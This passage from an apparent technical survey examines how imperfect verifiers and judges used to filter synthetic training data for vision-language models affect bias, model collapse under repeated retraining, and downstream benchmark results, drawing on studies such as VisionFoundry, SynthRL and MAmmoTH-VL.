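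Tests by Cai and colleagues provide some direct evidence about style. The judges rejected correct answers more often when the answers had no explanation. If half the correct answers in a pool had no explanation, one filter with the judges' average rejection rates would reduce that share modestly, to about 47%.

Text-only studies suggest other features to check. *TinyV* (2025) examined mathematical answers that an automatic checker had rejected but two language models had accepted. The most common causes of rejection were differences in language, formatting and notation. Strict tests for code can also reject working programs. A visual question-answering pipeline could similarly reject "2" when the reference answer is "two mugs".

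Difficulty is harder to assess, because hard questions and faulty ones both produce wrong answers. *STaD* (2026) filtered a text-only set of difficult mathematics questions from 1,324 to 773, and a language model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 46.4%. These figures imply that its accuracy on the removed questions was 22.9%. *STaD* interprets the rise as a sign that the filter removed ambiguous or noisy questions, but the filter could equally have removed valid but hard ones. The mix of topics stayed broadly similar, but that doesn't rule this out, because each topic contains both easy and hard questions.

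Unequal rejection can also be correct. *UPDESH* (2025), a synthetic text dataset in 13 Indian languages, had its highest rejection rate for translated data in Assamese, because the generator often wrote Bengali instead. Anyone comparing only rejection rates would have wrongly blamed the filter. Someone has to read the rejected samples to tell whether the generator or the filter is at fault, since a language detector might also mistake real Assamese for Bengali.

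Some findings from scraped data should apply to synthetic data because they concern the verifier. CLIP will still give low scores to captions in other languages and high scores for printed words, even if a model wrote the captions. The accepted-density formula holds whatever the source of the data. But the gaps between groups may differ from those measured in scraped data. They could be narrower because generated captions don't have the uneven quality of alt text, or wider if the generator makes more mistakes on unfamiliar places or objects. DataComp's filter discarded 70% of its pool, and a synthetic pipeline with a looser cut-off may distort its data less. Prompted judges may also have different biases from CLIP's, so the scraped-data audits are more useful for identifying groups to check than for predicting how much each one will lose.

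### Reweighting the data for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI reported that a filter had changed a model's output and that reweighting largely undid the change. Before training the image generator DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filters removed about 5% of the dataset and that most of the removed images were harmless. OpenAI accepted these false rejections deliberately, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

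To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered and unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered one produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by only about 9%, so a small average change across the dataset can accompany a large effect on a particular prompt. OpenAI suggested two causes: the web data may show women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may be biased.

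OpenAI's explanation of the remedy uses cats and dogs. If a dataset has equal numbers of each and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting the training loss on every dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image the weight

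w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so it would learn broad categories rather than reproduce the filter's exact decisions. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original values, and a fine-tuned version of the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

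The weights can also increase the influence of violent or sexual images that the filter missed, because images that resemble the rejected ones get the highest weights. For the next model, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### What quotas and reweighting cost

To compare the remedies, suppose the pool in the rare-scene example also contains 100 faulty captions of common scenes and 100 of rare scenes, and the verifier accepts 20% of each. Each remedy below restores the number of valid rare captions to 90, counting repeats.

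| Remedy | Valid rare captions | Faulty rare captions | Faulty share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 20 | 4.5% |
| Count each accepted rare caption twice | 90 | 40 | 6.3% |
| Generate twice as many rare captions | 90 | 40 | 6.3% |
| Lower the cut-off for rare scenes | 90 | 71 | 9.2% |

The last row again assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread. Generating more captions is the best option if the developer has the budget, because it adds new scenes, while reweighting only repeats the same 45. Neither method can recover a kind of scene that the verifier always rejects. Lowering the cut-off can, but it readmits the largest number of faulty captions.

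*VisionFoundry* runs its pipeline until the judge has accepted 1,000 samples for each of ten visual tasks, such as judging depth or relative distance. This quota keeps tasks with many rejections from ending up with fewer samples, but quality can still differ between tasks. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of faulty samples and rejects 10% of valid ones. If the generator gets 90% of its samples right on an easy task, about 12 of the 1,000 accepted samples will be faulty. If it gets only 30% right on a hard task, about 206 will be faulty.

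A quota also does not preserve the mix of scenes within a task. When an image still fails after a limited number of edits, the *VisionFoundry* pipeline discards the whole sample and selects a new combination of objects and attributes. The depth quota could fill up with scenes that are easy to generate and check. A separate quota for each type of scene would prevent this, but the developers would have to know in advance which types the judge tends to reject.

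## What happens when models are retrained repeatedly on what one verifier accepts?

Model collapse is the decline in performance that can occur when developers repeatedly train a model on its own output. Each generation of the model passes its errors on to the next, and the output tends to lose variety.

Filtering could prevent this, because a good verifier has information that the generator lacks. But if the verifier has an error, the loop repeats it in every round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out where such a loop ends in a case simple enough to analyze exactly.

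### A linear model of the loop

The data follow the equation

y = xᵀθ* + ξ

Here x is a list of input values, y is the response, ξ is normally distributed noise with variance σ², and θ* is the list of true coefficients. In a VLM pipeline, x would correspond to the image and question, and y to the answer. The loop has four steps:

1. Estimate the coefficients from a small set of real data by least squares.
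2. Generate responses to new inputs from the current estimate, with fresh noise of the same size as before.
3. Accept a response only if |y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.
4. Estimate the coefficients again from the accepted samples alone, then return to step 2.

The verifier represents plausible coefficients as a ball with centre θ_c and radius r, and σ_c allows for noise. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The generator receives only the verifier's yes-or-no decisions, not θ_c. In this model, the verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true coefficients θ*.

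Yi and colleagues chose inputs along perpendicular directions and kept the same number of accepted samples in each direction. This splits the problem into estimating several numbers separately, so following one number is enough to see how the retraining loop works.

### What one round adds and removes

Suppose the generator estimates a true value from n₀ real measurements, and the noise has variance 1. The mean squared error is then 1/n₀. After one round of training on n₁ accepted samples, it is approximately

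m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀

The numbers m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the mean, variance and third central moment (a measure of skew) of the noise that would pass the filter if the generator were exactly right. The first term is random variation in the synthetic sample, which a developer can make as small as desired by generating more data. The term m₁² is the bias that filtering adds, which is zero if the verifier's centre is the truth. The last term is mostly the random error remaining from the original estimate. Filtering removes extreme values, so m₂ is always less than 1 and an unbiased verifier shrinks this error.

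For example, a verifier that accepts values within 1.4 of its centre has an m₂ of about 0.5. If it were unbiased, it would lower the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0025 with 100 real measurements and plenty of synthetic samples. If its centre is off by b, one round moves the estimate by about b/2 in the wrong direction, which adds b²/4 to the error. A bias of about 0.17 cancels the whole gain. With 10,000 real measurements, a bias of only 0.017 cancels it, so a verifier that helps a poorly trained generator can make a well-trained one worse.

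### Convergence to the verifier's centre

Over many rounds, the verifier's influence builds up while that of the real data fades. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds

E‖θᵏ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ⁰ − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ

where θᵏ is the estimate after k rounds, p is the number of coefficients, nⱼ is the number of accepted samples per direction in round j, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The starting distance from the verifier's centre shrinks by at least a factor of ρ each round, and the remaining noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The estimate therefore converges to θ_c wherever it started. Without a verifier, each new estimate is just the old one plus noise, so nothing pulls it towards the truth or anywhere else.

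The verifier's strictness changes only how quickly the model moves toward the verifier's centre. Accepting values within 1.4 standard deviations of the centre roughly halves the remaining distance each round. A verifier that accepts everything within 3 standard deviations would reject only 0.3% of samples from a model already at its centre, but it would still reduce a small distance by about 2.7% each round and by half in about 26 rounds.

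Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 1, and each round halves the distance between a model's estimate and that centre. The table shows two models with different starting estimates. The acceptance rates are calculated for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a verifier that accepts values between −0.4 and 2.4.

| Round | Estimate | Error | Accepted | Estimate | Error | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
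| Start | −0.8 | 0.8 | 34% | 3 | 3 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 68% | 2 | 2 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 80% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 83% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 83% |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 84% | 1 | 1 | 84% |

The model that starts at −0.8 moves towards the verifier's centre and passes close to the truth on the way. Its error falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in one round, then rises towards 1, so it ends worse than it began. The model that starts at 3 improves in every round and ends with a third of its original error, even though the verifier is biased. The acceptance rates rise in almost the same way for both models, so they can't be used to tell which one is getting worse.

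The estimate settles at a centre only because the verifier rejects values on both sides of it. Yi and colleagues also prove that if the verifier has an upper limit but no lower one, the estimate eventually drifts below any value. A judge that rejected captions with too little detail but never those with too much might similarly push a captioning model toward more detail, although a real model can't add detail forever.

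### Digit images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The verifier was a network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, and they kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the mean and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images, with lower scores being better. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those images. Without filtering, quality deteriorated severely. Filtering therefore passed on much of what the verifier had learned from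 the real images. Because direct training worked better, filtering is most useful when a developer has access to a verifier but not to its training data.

Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, with some runs levelling off early and others getting worse. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved FID, though it still prevented collapse. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a better generator needs a less biased verifier.

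The pipeline selected the top 10% of each digit separately because a single ranking would have filled the dataset with the digits that are easiest to generate. Selecting this way protects the balance between digits but not the variety within each one. Yi and colleagues think the verifier rejected unusual ways of writing a digit too often, and that this partly explains why progress stopped.

A different measure showed the reversal that the theory predicts. The negative evidence lower bound (negative ELBO) measures how poorly the generator accounts for real test images, so lower is again better. In separate runs of 50 rounds, it improved until about round 10 to 15 and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID continued to improve in the later rounds, and the digits became sharper and cleaner. Yi and colleagues explain that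 their verifier emphasises how realistic an image looks rather than how well the model fits the data. A developer who tracked only a measure that shares the verifier's preferences would have missed the decline.

They also retrained a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. Filtered training improved the summaries before levelling off, while unfiltered training left them about as good as at the start. But the verifier scored each summary by its word overlap with a human-written one, which a pipeline for new data wouldn't have. The experiment is therefore evidence for the early gain from filtering, but it doesn't test the effect of a biased verifier.

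### How good a verifier must be for one round

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked when a single round of filtering gives good training data. Their generator assigns examples to one of two classes and gets a fraction p of the labels wrong. The verifier accepts a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, so ψ is its false acceptance rate and φ is one minus its false rejection rate. A linear classifier then trains on the accepted labels. The breakdown point is

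p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

As the amount of data grows without limit, the classifier's accuracy approaches 100% if p is below p* and 0% if p is above it. The accepted data contain correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so correct labels are the majority only when p is below p*. When p is above p*, most accepted labels are wrong, and because there are only two classes, the model learns the opposite of the truth.

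The table applies the formula to error rates from earlier sections. The judges' rates come from difficult questions whose answers included explanations.

| Verifier | Correct samples accepted | Wrong samples accepted | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Average of 14 VLM judges | 87.4% | 70.3% | 0.55 |
| Language model checking competition mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.71 |
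| The reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.97 |

By this measure, the average VLM judge was only slightly better than no filter. AceMath did best because its many false rejections hardly matter when the supply of data is unlimited.

With limited data, the switch is less sudden. In simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted samples gave better results than training on more. More data reduces random error but not the verifier's bias, so beyond some point a model trained on more samples mainly learns the bias more precisely.

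Feng and colleagues also trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind language models) to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. The generator got about 20% of answers correct to within 1%. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, while filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new model started to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 54% of wrong ones.

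That is less strict than the theory, which would require a p* of 0.80 for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. One likely reason is that numerical answers can be wrong in many different ways, so the model doesn't learn the same mistake from all of them. The verifier's errors were also random, not systematic.

Systematic errors can make p* misleading in a VLM pipeline. Suppose the generator is wrong about 60% of rare objects, and the verifier accepts right and wrong answers about them equally often. Most of the accepted answers about rare objects will then be wrong, even if p is well below p* for the dataset as a whole.

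Feng and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama-3 select among news summaries that Llama-2 had written. Llama-3 was the better summarizer, but training on its selection gave results similar to training on a random selection. Training on Llama-2's own selection worked better, and the estimated p* predicted this order.

### When the highest score wins

A loop that always favours higher scores has no centre at which to stop. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a generator that produces K candidates from its distribution p_t in round t. A user picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is a fixed reward, and the next generator trains on the picks. This is a softer form of best-of-n selection, and a verifier's score could take the place of the user's preference. For large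 K, the next generator's distribution is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where the average E is over the current generator's output. A small difference in score therefore compounds. If two kinds of caption are equally common and one scores 0.1 higher, the odds in its favour grow by about 10.5% per round and reach 148 to 1 after 50 rounds. This happens whether the higher score reflects accuracy or only smoother wording.

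Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. It stops rising only when every remaining output has the highest score that the original generator could produce, though outputs that tie for this score can still vary. In the limit of large K, t rounds of filtering give the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model. Repeated filtering can therefore exploit a verifier's errors as much as reinforcement learning does.

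Their experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shows that a seemingly neutral score can reduce variety. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and the pipeline kept 2,500. The reward was an image classifier's confidence in its own prediction, whatever the class. The average reward rose, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

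When two-thirds of the training data in each round was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still increased before levelling off. The theory guarantees that the loop stays close to the original distribution if filtered synthetic data makes up less than 1/K of the total, where K is the number of candidates the user picks from. With 16 candidates, the limit is about 6%. Real data also protects less well when someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to defend a CIFAR-10 generator against deliberately misleading choices.

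### Limits of an unbiased verifier

Removing the verifier's bias doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, preprint, October 2026) returns to linear regression but gives the verifier the true coefficients. The verifier accepts any response within δ of the correct value. Whether training on the accepted responses helps depends on δ, the amount of random noise σ̃ in the generator's responses, and the generator's own error, which is about √(d/n) for d coefficients estimated from n real samples.

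If the noise σ̃ is much larger than δ, the verifier mostly accepts responses in which the noise happened to cancel the generator's error. These responses contain new information, and training on them reduces the squared error inherited from the generator to a fraction of order (δ/σ̃)⁴. For example, if δ were half the noise, roughly a sixteenth of the squared error would remain. But if the noise is smaller than δ and δ is smaller than the generator's error, the generator gives almost the same response to an input every time. The verifier then accepts responses only to inputs that the generator already handles well, and the inherited error stays about the same.

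If a VLM always counts three mugs in a photograph of two, even a perfect verifier has no correct answer to accept. If the model sometimes says two, the verifier can keep that answer and training can correct the mistake. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. In their simulations, an intermediate level of noise gave the best results, because too much noise makes the accepted data less informative.

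A stricter threshold can also increase error when developers retrain only some of a model's parameters, which is common because it takes less computation. The fixed parameters keep their errors, which add variation to the training data for the others. As the threshold tightens, the total error first falls because the accepted responses are more accurate, then rises because too few samples remain to average out that variation. When Sheen and Zhou retrain all the parameters over several rounds, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round if δ is small enough relative to the noise, but it can't shrink quickly if δ is large.

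### Why the conclusions differ

Taken on their own, these results seem to disagree about whether filtering prevents collapse or causes it. The difference comes from their assumptions.

| Analysis | How the verifier selects | Error in the verifier | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Accepts responses near its centre | Centre differs from the truth | Many | Model converges to the centre |
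| Feng and colleagues | Accepts right and wrong labels at fixed rates | Accepts some wrong labels and rejects some right ones | One | Sudden switch at p* |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Favours the highest score among K | Any gap between score and quality | Many | Only the highest-scoring outputs remain |
| Sheen and Zhou | Accepts responses near the truth | None | One, extended to many | Gain depends on threshold and noise |

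The biggest difference is that the generator in the regression loops adds noise of a fixed size in every round, so its responses can never become less varied. Ferbach and colleagues' generator can learn the whole distribution of accepted samples, which can become narrower each round. Yi and colleagues therefore find that filtering prevents collapse, measured by distance from the true coefficients, while Ferbach and colleagues find a loss of diversity that the regression model can't represent. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory reduces quality and diversity to one distance.

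Feng and colleagues get perfect accuracy from an imperfect verifier because their classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. Wrong labels don't move that boundary as long as they are a minority and the errors are balanced. In regression, any bias in the accepted responses moves the estimate, so the result changes gradually with the verifier's quality.

The effect of repeated retraining also depends on whether the verifier gives a pass-or-fail verdict or a graded score. If a generator learned the accepted distribution exactly and the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same sample, only the first round would change the model, since every later sample would pass. The regression loops keep changing the model because fresh noise always produces new samples to reject. In the loop of Ferbach and colleagues, graded scores keep the model changing. A pipeline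 that keeps the top few per cent of samples by score is closer to their theory, while one that checks answers against a tolerance is closer to the regression loops.

How real data is used also affects where the loop ends. Yi and colleagues use it only for the starting estimate. If half the training data in each round of the one-dimensional example were fresh real data with a mean of 0, the estimate would settle at 1/3 instead of 1. This would reduce the effect of the verifier's bias but not remove it.

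### Images with text and verifiers that change

None of these four analyses models the relation between an image and its description. The regression analysis comes closest, because its verifier judges a response given an input. A verifier that judged answers by their wording alone would correspond to a centre where every image coefficient is zero. The theorem of Yi and colleagues implies that the loop would then converge to a model whose answers don't depend on the image. This extrapolates from linear regression, and a real VLM judge usually makes some use of the image.

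Yi and colleagues also keep the same number of samples for each input direction, so their filter can't remove difficult images from the data. Sheen and Zhou draw inputs at random and let the filter change which inputs remain, but their verifier has access to the ground truth. A biased verifier that also removes some kinds of image would combine both problems.

All four analyses also keep the verifier fixed, whereas developers replace theirs. For example, Alibaba used Qwen2.5-VL to filter training data for Qwen3-VL, and Qwen3-VL could in turn filter data for a later model. Each verifier might then inherit errors that the previous one accepted.

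*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users select a generator's outputs, and their preferences move each round towards the average features of what it produces. If training uses only the selected outputs, any kind of output with a large enough initial advantage in both the generator's distribution and the users' preferences eventually takes over. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point rather than on a fixed standard of quality. With enough reference data in every round, the loop reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. A verifier retrained on accepted samples could behave similarly, but the paper doesn't model one.

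The self-play system *VisPlay* uses images and text, and its verifier, the solver's majority vote, changes over time. Its labels became less accurate, but the changing vote may not be the only reason, because the questions changed too.

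## Does filtering with an imperfect verifier still produce a better model?

In the theory of repeated retraining, a biased verifier can improve a model for a round or two before its errors take over. A developer who filters only once may therefore still come out ahead. To find out, a researcher would take one pool of candidates and train the same model in the same way on four versions of it:

1. every candidate, unfiltered
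2. a random subset as large as the verifier's selection
3. the verifier's selection
4. a selection of the same size made by people

Comparing the full pool with the random subset shows how the amount of data affects the model. Comparing the random subset with the verifier's selection shows whether the verifier's choices help, and comparing the verifier's selection with the human one shows how much the verifier's mistakes hurt the model. The researcher would also need the model's score without any of this data, because even the best of the four datasets could make the model worse.

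Five studies contain parts of this comparison. *VisionFoundry* generates images and questions to teach visual perception. *SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) generates harder versions of mathematics questions about images. *MAmmoTH-VL* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) rewrites existing visual questions so that the answers include step-by-step reasoning. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* builds new questions from a VLM's mistakes. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies its classifier, UniFilter, to scraped captions and web pages, so only the classifier's training data is synthetic.

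| Study | Trained on unfiltered data | Same amount as the filtered set | Trained on human-filtered data | Human check of the verifier or its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VisionFoundry* | yes | yes, 1,000 samples | no | 140 candidates |
| Wu and colleagues | yes | not stated | no | none reported |
| Guo and colleagues | yes | yes, 1 million samples | no | 60 items |
| *Learning from Reasoning Failures* | no | – | no | 200 samples |
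| Wang and colleagues | yes | yes, 5 billion tokens | no | none reported |

None of the five has a human-filtered set, so they can show whether a verifier helps but not how much its errors worsen the model.

### Verified and unverified data

*VisionFoundry* has the most closely matched comparison of training with and without verification. GPT-5.2 writes a question, its answer and an image prompt that contains the answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image generates the image, and Gemini-3-Pro checks whether it matches a one-sentence statement of the answer. For one task, judging orientation and direction, the developers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 accepted samples and, separately, on 1,000 unverified ones. The unverified scores below are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

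| Benchmark | Before training | Unverified data | Verified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench-2D (spatial perception) | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 65.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 48.1 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 62.3 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 82.7 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| Average | 65.1 | 65.0 | 66.1 |

The verified data raised the average score by one point, while the unverified data did not raise it. But the comparison leaves out CV-Bench-3D, where the verified data for this task gave its largest gain, from 66.0 to 73.9. Unverified data might have produced much of that gain too.

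The difference may be small partly because most of the candidates were already correct. In a separate run, a manual audit of 140 candidates found 109 correct and 31 wrong. The verifier accepted 99 of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones, a false rejection rate of 9.2% and a false acceptance rate of 3.2%. Filtering therefore cut the faulty share from 22% to 1%. With only 31 faulty candidates, the result is also consistent with a false acceptance rate as high as about 17%. The developers give an example of each type of error, and both involve direction, which this task is meant to teach. The verifier accepted a sailboat whose bow points right instead of left and rejected a forklift that does face the camera.

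Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. They selected mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they planned to train, answered correctly in at least 12 of 16 attempts. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which did not receive the answers, rewrote each question to make it harder without changing its answer. Qwen then attempted the new question 16 times. The pipeline accepted the question if at least four attempts gave the original answer and Qwen had at least two fewer correct attempts than on the original question.

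The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of visual mathematics, starting from 4,000 original questions.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original questions only | 56.5% |
| With synthetic questions, unverified | 55.8% |
| With synthetic questions, verified by one Qwen attempt | 56.5% |
| With synthetic questions, verified by 16 Qwen attempts | 57.2% |
| With synthetic questions, verified by Gemini-2.0-Flash | 55.7% |

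Adding unverified questions lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding fully verified ones raised it by 0.7. With single-attempt verification, the model scored the same as it did without synthetic data. The differences are small, and no margin of error is stated. Wu and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the same five benchmarks, which probably raises every figure a little. They don't give the number of synthetic questions in each version, so some of the differences may come from the amount of data. The five individual scores for the unverified version average 55.6%, not the reported 55.8%, so the order of the two lowest results is uncertain.

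Filtering made a much larger difference for Guo and colleagues. They used InternVL2-Llama3-76B, a large open VLM, to rewrite brief answers as detailed ones, then had the same model judge whether each question and answer were logically correct for the image. It rejected 8.2% of general questions, 48.4% of those about charts and 54.9% of those that required reading text. They then randomly sampled one million examples each from the unfiltered and filtered data, and trained the same small VLM, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on each set.

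| Group of benchmarks | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | 36.7 | 42.6 |
| Charts and documents | 49.2 | 62.3 |
| Real-world interaction and preference | 49.8 | 52.7 |

The largest gain came on charts and documents, where the judge had rejected about half the data. The million filtered samples probably included fewer charts and documents than the million unfiltered ones, so training on more of them can't explain the improvement. The more likely cause is the removal of wrong answers.

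Rewriting the data without filtering it may even have hurt performance. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 samples of the original data, and it scored 57.1 on charts and documents. The model trained on unfiltered rewritten data scored 49.2, although the two experiments used different amounts of data.

The human check in this study is too small to show how many wrong charts the judge let through. Three people and the judge marked 60 items as good or bad. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.55 among the three people and 0.64 when the judge replaced one of them. The judge therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, but these scores don't give its false acceptance rate for any type of question. The judge had also largely written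 the text it was marking, and judges tend to favour their own output.

### Gains from difficulty and length

A gain from filtering may come from some property other than correctness that the verifier selects for, so it doesn't prove that the verifier recognises correct samples. In *SynthRL*, the verifier also selects questions by difficulty. This matters because training uses GRPO, where a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong teaches it nothing, since all the advantages are zero. The original questions chosen for rewriting averaged 15.1 correct attempts out of 16, while the accepted new ones averaged 6.3. The accepted questions were therefore more useful for training Qwen, even apart from their correctness.

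This matters for the version with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the verifier, because Gemini is better than Qwen at this kind of mathematics (59.3% accuracy against 47.9% on the MathVerse benchmark). A question that Gemini answers correctly only some of the time may be too hard for Qwen. If Gemini gets all 16 attempts right, the difficulty rule rejects the question, even if it would have suited Qwen well. The low score of 55.7% may therefore reflect badly chosen difficulty, and it doesn't show that Gemini was worse at recognising valid questions.

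The rule also does not test correctness directly. A question can pass if rewriting changes the right answer but Qwen still gives the old one in a quarter of its attempts. Wu and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and removed yes-or-no questions because lucky guesses could otherwise satisfy the verifier. With four options, random guessing would produce at least four correct attempts out of 16 about 60% of the time. The verification shows only that Qwen can reach the original answer, although Wu and colleagues describe it as guaranteed.

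Length may explain part of UniFilter's success. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet write captions and documents for real images at four levels of quality, from unrelated text to accurate, detailed text. They trained a small VLM as a classifier to predict the level, and it reached 94.8% accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind. They then kept the 15% of web pages with the highest scores and trained a VLM on 5 billion tokens from these pages and 5 billion tokens of captions.

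For comparison, they trained the same model on unfiltered pages and on pages filtered with a Data Filtering Network (DFN), a version of CLIP trained further to select data. DFN removed individual images that matched none of the text on their page. All three models used the same captions and the same number of tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five visual question-answering datasets for different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

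| Worked examples | Unfiltered | DFN | UniFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 |

UniFilter's pages averaged 3.15 images and about 1,630 tokens of text, compared with 1.98 images and about 840 tokens for unfiltered pages. Longer pages could be better preparation for prompts with worked examples, which are also long sequences of images and text, whether or not the pages are more accurate. The instructions for the highest quality level specified comprehensive, detailed documents, which could have trained the classifier to score longer pages higher. A comparison with a random sample of equally long pages would have separated the effect of length from that of accuracy.

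### A model that checks its own training data

A verifier doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it helps to train. *VisionFoundry* replaced its verifier, Gemini-3-Pro, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the small VLM it then trained on the accepted data. Both versions used the open model Qwen-Image-2512 to generate images and kept 1,000 samples of the same task. The table shows the gain in points over the model before training.

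| Benchmark | Verified by Gemini-3-Pro | Verified by Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench-2D | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| CV-Bench-3D | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| BLINK | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The average gain was 2.1 points with either verifier. The developers conclude that the benefits of their pipeline don't come only from a stronger verifier. But the small model may have verified the samples well enough, or verification may have made little difference to either version. A third set, of unverified samples with pictures from Qwen-Image, would have helped tell these explanations apart.

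The task also suits a weak verifier, which only has to check one short statement against one picture, and the statement contains the intended answer. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, so the small model wasn't checking text it had written. Self-verification could work much worse for long captions, where the verifier has to find the false detail itself, or for answers that the same model has written.

The developers then used the small model to verify 10,000 samples across ten tasks. Training on these raised scores by 9.2 points on CV-Bench-3D and 2.0 on CV-Bench-2D. The main version of the dataset, which used Gemini models for both image generation and verification, raised them by 10.5 and 5.1. Because the image generator changed along with the verifier, the weaker result on CV-Bench-2D may not be due to verification. The developers compared the model trained on self-verified data only with the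 same model before training.

That kind of comparison can make gains from other causes look like the result of a dataset's accuracy. Another VLM, MiMo-VL-7B, scored 50.5 on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, before training on the main dataset and 81.6 after. The developers suggest that its perception improved. But they trained and tested the model with its usual reasoning switched off, so it may mainly have learned to give short answers in the expected form, which it could also have learned from unverified data.

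### Better results despite accepted errors

Training data can help even when a noticeable share of it is wrong. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures*, GPT-4o examined questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered incorrectly, suggested reasons for the mistakes and wrote new questions that require similar reasoning. Some used the original photographs and others generated images. GPT-4o then rated the samples, and only those rated 3 out of 3 entered the dataset, which contains about 554,000 samples.

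Three of the study's authors rated 200 samples on the same scale, and the correctness of the answers averaged 2.78 out of 3. This means they gave less than a 3 in roughly 11% to 22% of their ratings, depending on whether the lower scores were 1s or 2s, although GPT-4o had considered these samples fully correct. Human filtering could make a real difference here, whereas in *VisionFoundry*'s audit people would have removed only one more sample in a hundred.

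Even so, the dataset improved the model. The table compares LLaVA with no added data, with real training questions from each benchmark, and with the same number of synthetic questions.

| Benchmark | Nothing added | Real questions added | Synthetic questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (text-rich images) | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
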